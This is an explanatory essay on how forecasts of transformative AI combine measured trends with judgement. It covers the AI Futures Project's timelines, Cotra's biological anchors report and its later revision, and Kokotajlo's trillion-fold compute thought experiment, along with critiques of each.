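# Intuition and evidence in forecasts of transformative AI

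## What a timeline forecast is made of

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, given as probabilities for a range of dates. In much of the literature, the milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Foundations use these forecasts to choose what to fund, and policy researchers recommend that governments use them for planning.

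Nobody has ever seen TAI arrive, so every forecast of it combines measured quantities, such as the computation used to train AI systems, with judgements about things that no one can yet measure, such as how much computation would be enough. A judgement here is an input that a person chooses and that the data do not determine. These choices strongly affect the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

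### Probabilities over dates

In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave TAI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Each figure is the cumulative probability that TAI has arrived by that date, so the figures can't fall over time. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a chance of somewhat under 40% that TAI arrives between 2036 and 2060, and about 17% that it arrives between 2060 and 2100. The remaining probability, about a third, is the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

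The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2060 in Karnofsky's forecast. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10% and 90%. Forecasters rarely give an average date, because any probability of "never" makes the average infinite.

A more recent example comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes a timelines model and revises its forecasts every few months. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates in August, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

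| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work on the same model and share their evidence. Their 10th percentiles fall within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Most of the disagreement is therefore in the right tail of the distribution, which covers what happens if AC does not come soon. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that growth in computation and human research labor slows the further ahead one projects. Each year then adds less progress than the one before, so the remaining probability is spread thinly over decades.

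A long right tail also makes the median later than the mode, the single most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. The year in the title was their mode, and their medians were somewhat later. A reader could easily take 2027 for the year by which they thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive, so in November 2025 they added a note to the page to prevent that misunderstanding.

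### Which milestone

Karnofsky's figures are for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Neither has to arrive at the same time as AC, since an AI company could stop needing programmers well before the wider economy changes.

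In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues treat the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because employers would probably not wait that long to use machines that are better at everything. Wording probably explains some of it. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing alone, with the definition held fixed, at ten to fifteen years.

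By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had shifted its attention to two further milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought the first milestone likely to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. These forecasts disagree about the same milestone, whereas a 2027 date for AC and a 2047 date for human-level machines may be compatible.

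### Probability for an event with no past cases

Forecasters of transformative AI have no record of similar cases to consult. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can look up how often it rained on similar days, and a founder who expects to build the next Google (one of Karnofsky's examples) has to consider the very many startups that became nothing like it. For transformative AI, counting the centuries of human existence gives a very different starting point from counting the years since AI research began in 1956, and choosing what to count is already a matter of judgement.

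Forecasters fall back on subjective probability, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s by linking degrees of belief to bets. Someone who is 30% confident that AC will arrive by the end of 2030 should consider $30 a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $100 if it does.

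The prices must also be coherent, meaning that no set of trades at those prices guarantees a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 40% chance by 2030 and, on another day, a 30% chance by 2035. At those prices, the forecaster will buy a 2030 ticket for $40 and sell a 2035 ticket for $30. If AC arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If it arrives after 2035 or never, neither ticket pays. The forecaster loses $10 in either case, and loses $110 if AC arrives between 2031 and 2035, because only the ticket they sold pays $100.

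Coherence is a weak test, though, because it only rules out contradictions. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's rows in the table both pass it. A refusal to bet does not necessarily show doubt, because money won after AI has transformed the economy may be worth little to the winner. Bayes' rule describes how to update a degree of belief on new evidence, but it requires a starting belief. Checking a forecaster's record would normally help, but Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Deferring to specialists does not help much either. Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines* that no job or credential makes someone an expert on this question, and that building AI systems is different from forecasting them.

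### Units and simulation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. These numbers are so large that forecasters use orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as many FLOP with a method that needs a third as many for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, generally 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The best-known measurements come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

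Monte Carlo simulation turns uncertain inputs into a distribution of dates. A computer draws a value for each input from the range the forecaster finds plausible, calculates the arrival date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the milestone arrives before 2030 is the forecast's probability of arrival before 2030. The resulting smooth curve can look more scientific than it is, because even ten thousand runs only show precisely what the assumptions imply and add no evidence for them.

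### Four kinds of input

The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a model small enough to take apart by hand. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the gain is uplift minus one. Lifland and colleagues assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an AC. If U is today's uplift, A the uplift at AC and D the doubling time, then

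wait until AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for today, 20x for AC and five months for the doubling time. The gain has to grow nineteenfold. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. His median in the table is six months earlier. It comes from his all-things-considered forecast, a final distribution that also draws on other methods and on whatever he thinks the models leave out.

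These three numbers rest on inputs of quite different quality. METR measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers. The doubling time starts from an extrapolation of a measured trend in surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. At that rate, the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecast uses 3.5 months instead because one new model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend.

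The 2x for today's uplift is a judgement supported by stated arguments. Kokotajlo treats METR's 1.04x as something like a lower bound. He also considers the employees' 4x and a private estimate of 1.7x by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all AI research labor and so presumably understates the uplift for coding. He doesn't calculate the 2x from these numbers, but readers can see his reasons and dispute them, which they couldn't do with a bare judgement. Kokotajlo lengthens the doubling time again, from about 3.5 months to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt have a subjective sense that the gain doubles more slowly. Their being well informed is some reason to defer to them, but nobody else can examine the basis for that sense.

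The formula shows how much each choice affects the forecast. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC moves from May 2028 to November 2027. Raising the AC threshold from 20x to 32x, the median figure in the group's full model, delays AC by less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more than either, although it is the input that sounds most like a plain fact about the present. Starting from the employees' 4x gives September 2027, and starting from the top of METR's range, 1.2x, gives May 2029.

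That input also shows that the kinds overlap. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part in the study, and anyone who uses the measurement has to judge by how much. Extrapolation depends even more on judgement, because the forecaster must first choose a trend. The AI Futures Project originally extrapolated time horizons but now prefers uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC (perhaps no finite one does) and because people disagree about whether the trend is superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last.

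Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the time-horizon trend for another reason. Tasks that a computer can grade are tidier than real work, and in OpenAI's internal data the length of real tasks that AI completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, saying that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two forecasts therefore extend data on different companies and different quantities.

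Agreement between methods does not show that a forecast is right either. In August, Lifland and colleagues found that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for AC, which they found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, they read METR's estimate as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

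### Intuition pumps

A judgement given without reasons is hard to argue with, but a thought experiment can sometimes draw it out and test it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pumps" for these thought experiments in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in *The Chinese Room Argument*, people pass notes in Chinese to Searle, who sits by himself in a closed room and works out each reply by carrying out a program's instructions by hand. His answers convince the people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program does not amount to understanding a language.

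Dennett complained that the story was used in place of an argument. He admitted to John Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, that his first use of the term was derogatory, and said of the devices, "They're not arguments, they're stories." He never objected to the devices themselves. In 1980 he thought of them mainly as tools for persuading and teaching, but he had given them a larger role by his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces this change through long quotations. On the later view, a well-made pump may produce a reliable intuition and so prevent a tempting mistake. If the intuition still seems dubious, the pump can help people notice what is wrong with its presuppositions.

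Intuition pumps mislead when a detail that looks incidental is producing the intuition. In *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) proposed testing for this by treating the story as a machine with knobs and turning them to see whether the intuition persists. They found five knobs on the Chinese Room: the material of the simulation, the level of detail at which it copies the brain, its physical size, the kind of agent that carries out the steps, and the speed. Searle's settings are paper, the level of concepts, a room, a human being, and one step every few seconds. In the philosopher John Haugeland's version, a woman's neurons can no longer signal to each other, so a tiny, extremely fast demon stimulates each synapse at the right moment. This version makes it much easier to take the woman's point of view, and harder to think that the demon's ignorance settles whether she understands.

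The wording of a thought experiment can also affect the intuition it produces. Searle had described the system as a person plus "bits of paper". In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett suggested "the Library of Congress with its attendant staff" as a fairer picture of a program that could hold a conversation. Searle replied that size was irrelevant, because a system of any size still has no way to attach meaning to its symbols. Varying a detail can show that an intuition depends on it, but Searle was arguing about whether the detail should matter, which is a separate question. A Times Higher Education review of Dennett's 2013 book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, makes a related objection to the term "intuition pump", saying that thought experiments often appeal to conceptual truths or to consistency, which are more than hunches.

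Forecasters can apply the test more precisely than philosophers because the answers to their intuition pumps are probabilities. Someone can change one detail of the story, ask again, and record how many percentage points the answer moves. Dennett also had a rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. This rule is awkward for forecasters because their best-known intuition pump involves imagining a trillion times more computation.

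## Where judgement enters a compute-based model: the biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that training TAI would take roughly a trillion times as much compute as the largest AI training runs of 2020. She based the estimate on comparisons of AI systems with human brains, genomes and the whole history of animal evolution, and her best guess put the median date for TAI in the early 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. He thinks that most of its premises held up but that its date was about twenty years too late.

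Cotra treats computation as the main bottleneck. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, this replaces a vague question about AI with a concrete one about FLOP. TAI becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) × C(t) ≥ R / A(t).

R is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and A(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have since cut that requirement. C(t) is the FLOP a dollar buys, and S(t) is what a company will spend on its largest training run. Cotra gives R a wide probability distribution but enters the other three as fixed curves.

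The inequality can be used to estimate when TAI will arrive only if money is the limiting factor. Karnofsky points out that a company also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the right task, which may be prohibitively hard.

### Six estimates of the computation needed

Cotra knew the brain-based estimates best and gave them the most weight. For these,

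training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the equivalent of one second of human thought. A companion report by Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Cotra raised this tenfold because she expected AI designs to be less efficient than brains. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, so she estimated P from F, getting about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra extrapolated from measurements of how this number grows with model size, using an α of about 0.8.

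That leaves H, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much subjective time the model must work through per example to get useful feedback. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every word, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found H the most contentious part of the analysis.

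A small model in the report shows why people disagreed about the effective horizon. Suppose a fraction q of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. The choice of q depends on how well short skills transfer to long ones, and Cotra had no data to settle that. She started out favoring long horizons and ended up very uncertain. She split the range into three anchors, called Short, Medium and Long Horizon.

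Her other three anchors use different biological quantities. The Genome anchor keeps a brain-sized amount of computation but allows only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubted this, partly because mouse genomes are about as large as ours. If the anchor were right, researchers should already have been able to build, for a few million dollars, a system of roughly mouse scale that could quickly learn a new video game. They had tried to build such fast learners without success.

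The Lifetime anchor counts the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. The result is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because AI learns from far more data than people do. (GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read.)

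For the Evolution anchor, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Those figures treat the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm. She saw reasons to lower the result, since engineers should be able to improve on natural selection, but left it unchanged, partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as that done by DNA.

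| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times a human upbringing | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short Horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium Horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
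| Long Horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The Lifetime median in the table includes one correction. Cotra argued that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out anything below the amount used to train AlphaStar and discounted values up to 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the Lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of Short Horizon's and very little from the rest.

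### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra started with Evolution, the anchor that requires the most computation. She gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough, because she thought researchers had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognizing objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. She then gave an 80% chance that the Long Horizon anchor or one requiring less computation would be enough, and divided that 80% among those anchors according to how plausible each seemed. She wrote that this division depends on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She could understand someone giving these anchors about a third in total instead of 80%.

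The 10% weight on "none of these" has a large effect on the forecast, because Cotra assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive before 2100. She thought 25% would also be defensible. Raising the weight to 25% and shrinking the others in proportion lowers every probability in the forecast by a sixth. This delays the median by more than a decade, to about 2064, the year her original curve reached 60%.

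### From computation to a date

For the remaining inputs, Cotra mostly extended past trends. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to keep growing until the size of the economy limited it. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, and she capped the total improvement by 2100 at two to five orders of magnitude, with both the rate and the cap varying by anchor.

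| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Computation in the brain | Estimated from counts of synapses and how often they fire |
| Extra computation for AI over the brain | Judged: a factor of ten |
| Growth of training data with model size | Measured on existing models, then extrapolated over several OOMs |
| Effective horizon length | Judged |
| Weights on the anchors | Judged |
| Price of computation | Measured, then extrapolated |
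| Willingness to spend | Judged, with past spending as a guide |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Measured on image classifiers, then slowed by judgement |
| Limit on algorithmic progress | Judged |

The Medium Horizon anchor shows how these combine. At 2020 prices, its 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra assumes the FLOP requirement halves every two years until it has fallen by three orders of magnitude, which would take ten halvings, or until 2040. A dollar would then buy 256 times as much computation as in 2020, so the run would cost about $1.2 trillion. By 2050, cheaper hardware alone would cut the cost to about $73 billion, which a large company might pay.

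Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results:

| Chance of TAI by | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Under all three settings, TAI is more likely than not this century. But for 2036, the aggressive figure is more than twenty times the conservative one, so the model gives little guidance to anyone deciding what to fund in the next few years until they have made the judgements themselves. Karnofsky, whose own forecast is close to Cotra's best guess, notes that Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away.

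### One slowed trend

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who in 2020 retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early and influential classifier. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. An older survey of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

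Cotra then lengthened these times, for reasons that Alexander quotes. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She admitted that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Hernandez and Brown had already found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems, which was some evidence against lengthening the times.

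Five years of data gave a much higher rate. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions with measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development. According to Alexander, the two had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close, but they had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, and the real figure was about 3x. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year.

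At a constant growth rate g, twelve OOMs take 12 / log₁₀(g) years. That is 21.6 years at 3.6x and 11.7 years at 10.7x. Changing one part at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Algorithms at the measured 16-month halving time | 4.7x | 18.0 |
| Algorithms improving 3x a year | 8.3x | 13.1 |
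| All of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Cotra's decision to slow the measured trend accounts for about three and a half of the ten years. The choice of that trend accounts for another five. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra warned readers clearly about the slowing, but choosing the trend was also a judgement, and it accounts for more of the ten years.

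The 3.6x figure may be wrong, because Alexander also gives 3.6x as Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of physical computation alone. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which appears to be Crox's report card, gives growth of 2.5x a year under Davidson's original settings and about 12x with the newer data. Twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second, which would strengthen the conclusion.

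Constant growth also leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which have had less attention than her halving times. At 3x a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years. At that rate, AI developers would already have made nearly all the progress she allowed for the Medium Horizon anchor through 2100. In the earlier example, progress had already reached the limit by 2040, so a faster rate alone would not change the 2050 cost of $73 billion. With 3x a year and no limit, the same run would cost about $20 billion in 2032.

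### Why the anchor weights mattered less

Critics mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, and many people found it strange to forecast AI by counting worms. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the Medium Horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. A tenfold change in the requirement also moves the date by only 1.8 years at 3.6x annual growth, and by just under a year at 10.7x.

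But he overstates the case when he says that the differences between horizons hardly matter over twelve OOMs. Short and Long Horizon are seven OOMs apart, which is more than twelve years at the slower growth rate. Weights on either side of the center can cancel out, but moving the center directly changes the forecast date.

*Takeoff speeds update* revises Davidson's date for full automation of the economy, partly on the basis of judgement. Epoch AI's growth data alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The second change cut the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the judgement that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Together the two changes gave late 2028, and the headline date of around 2030 is the average of the update's central, aggressive and conservative scenarios. About half of the shift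 came from the judgement about what AI could already do, although Alexander credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers.

Alexander also thinks METR's time horizons rule out the Short Horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is about the examples used to train it. A model trained largely to predict the next word may complete tasks that take people hours, which is roughly what the Short Horizon anchor assumes. Developers now train on longer tasks too, so the anchor remains hard to judge.

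### Fixed values and overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research saw part of the problem two years after the report appeared. He argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, and his own version of the model had a median of 2036. He also thought the model overconfident, because it used fixed values for the price of computation and for algorithmic progress where it should have used distributions that change over time. (Superforecasters in a tournament later disagreed substantially with Cotra on these inputs and on spending, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports.)

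If growth is always 3.6x a year, TAI can arrive within twelve years of 2020 only if it needs less than about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is well below the Short Horizon median, so an early date is unlikely under the model. None of its simulated futures combines an average requirement with unusually fast growth, although that is close to what Alexander thinks happened. He notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median view in early 2026.

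Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions varied the inputs, and readers could change them in a spreadsheet. But her best-guess distribution left out most of the uncertainty about growth. If she had included a range of growth rates in the simulation, she could have measured how much each input contributed to the spread in dates. Alexander thinks this analysis would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

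### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Some readers doubted that her new percentages were consistent with each other. Her most important reason for the update was that she had changed her view of what would count as transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI, because the resulting systems could quickly learn to do the rest. For example, if developers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times as productive would reduce that to one year.

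This lower bar also changed her view of horizons. Her main argument for long horizons had been that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that training this ability now took less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. Coding gives quick feedback, and there is a great deal of code online to learn from. She therefore put significant weight on simply scaling up language models, with an effective horizon of about one subjective second, compared with the Short Horizon median of 32. At 3.6x growth per year, that difference amounts to about 2.7 years.

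Other changes came from evidence. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which moved her forecast another 1.8 years earlier. In the other direction, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, faster than she had assumed, which raised the cost of training a brain-sized model.

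She was open about pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision might make her earlier work look unreasonable, which was a reason to revise slowly. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years nearly all the criticism she heard was that her timelines were too long.

Cotra said that she had not thought much about her trends for algorithms, prices and spending, and that growing investment and AI's own contribution to research could speed them up. But her list of reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. One reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, because Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had told people that newer data suggested it doubled every year. In the twelve-OOM calculation, switching to a one-year doubling time would have shortened the timeline by about five and a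 half years, more than the shorter horizon and the corrected price combined.

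## How an intuition pump moves a probability: the trillion-fold compute thought experiment

Daniel Kokotajlo spent a few months trying out his own judgements in Cotra's spreadsheet. Some changes made little difference. For example, Cotra expected the price of computation to fall more slowly than it had in the past, but restoring the faster historical rate only moved her median from the early 2050s to about 2045. The distribution of R, the FLOP needed to train TAI with 2020 methods, made the biggest difference. Cotra put about half of its probability above 10³⁵ FLOP, which Kokotajlo thought was far too much.

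Few people have an intuitive sense of numbers as large as 10³⁵, so Kokotajlo (2021) turned the question into a story in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He openly called the story an intuition pump.

### The Compute Fairy

In 2016 a Compute Fairy makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. AI researchers have the same ideas as in real life, but DeepMind now spends 10³⁵ FLOP on its StarCraft player instead of 10²³, and OpenAI does the same with its language model. Kokotajlo asks what AI projects could build over the next five years, and suggests thinking about it for five minutes before reading his own answers:

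| Project | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge the StarCraft player to the size of a human brain, then train it on the 30,000 games in the Steam library and on predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with almost a million times GPT-3's parameters, link calls to it into "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks, and breed the best bureaucracies for 50,000 generations |
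| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world, with food as the reward for solving puzzles |
| Skunkworks | Give engineering simulations a million times more computation, and improve each design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Scan a brain, simulate its neurons, fill the gaps with plausible guesses, and adjust the guesses until the simulation learns |

Crystal Nights fits the budget only on optimistic assumptions. Cotra estimated that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo suggests several shortcuts, such as starting with large-brained land animals and selecting directly for intelligence, much as dog breeders get results faster than nature does. At Neuromorph's figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP to simulate one brain for a year, the budget would cover 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains,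 each simulated for a year.

He then asks how likely TAI would be to appear by the end of 2020 in this imagined history, and answers 90%. On his inside view, meaning his own reasoning before he allows for error or for other people's disagreement, he would say 99%, because all five projects seem to him likely to produce something transformative.

### From a reaction to a date

This second question is how likely R is to be below 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median was about 10³⁵, so her distribution implies an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated this by holding a ruler to her graph, and would be surprised if the true figure were outside 45% to 55%. A reader who answers 80% can use that number in Cotra's model instead.

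Kokotajlo does this by scaling up the part of Cotra's distribution below 10³⁵, keeping its shape, until it contains 80% of the probability. This multiplies every cumulative probability up to that point by 1.6. Cotra's model ties each compute requirement to an approximate date, so the chance of TAI by each date before her median also rises 1.6-fold. Her 30% chance by shortly after 2040 becomes 48%, which puts the new median about ten years before hers.

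For any answer p of at least 50%, the new median falls where Cotra's original curve reached 0.25 / p. For lower answers the probability above 10³⁵ grows instead, and the median moves later. Interpolating between the known points on her curve gives these rough dates:

| Chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough | Cotra's original probability at the new median | New median |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | about 2080 |
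| 50% | 50% | early 2050s |
| 65% | 38% | mid-2040s |
| 80% | 31% | early 2040s |
| 90% | 28% | about 2040 |

Changing the answer from 80% to 90% moves the median by only a year or two, while an answer of 20% delays it by almost thirty years. Kokotajlo thinks his procedure understates the effect of high answers because it leaves a sharp drop in the distribution at 10³⁵. Nobody has a good reason to think that a requirement just below that number is much more likely than one just above it, and smoothing the drop would shift some probability to lower requirements and earlier dates.

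The effect on the next few years is harder to establish. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, found the projects worrying but objected that Kokotajlo never defended the premise that developers could get a trillion times more computation soon. He replied that he didn't believe it either, and was using the trillion-fold case to draw conclusions about smaller increases. Suppose someone who knows little about bridges thinks a local one could need anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. That rules out the highest estimates and makes all the lower ones more likely.

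A commenter on the review answered with a game involving two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3 and raises the chance of a 2 to 50%, but the chance of a 1 stays at 50%. Similarly, TAI after only six OOMs might depend on AI scaling surprisingly well, and a story about twelve OOMs might provide no evidence about whether it will.

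Kokotajlo conceded that readers shouldn't always scale up all the lower estimates equally. But he thought that anyone who gives twelve orders of magnitude more compute an 80% chance of being enough should give nine at least 50% and six about 25%, because a steeper curve would imply too much confidence about where the threshold lies. That seems reasonable, but it is a further judgement about the shape of the curve, for which the Compute Fairy thought experiment provides no support.

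### Large inputs and unstated outcomes

A later reviewer on LessWrong made the more basic criticism that the examples mostly describe how much computation goes into each project and leave the reader to assume that something impressive comes out. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that engineering simulations would benefit from more computation. The reviewer also shrank Amp(GPT-7) to GPT-3's training budget, which would be enough for about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations. Nobody had bothered to try this. Kokotajlo gives no reason to think that 50,000 generations are enough if 1,600 are too few.

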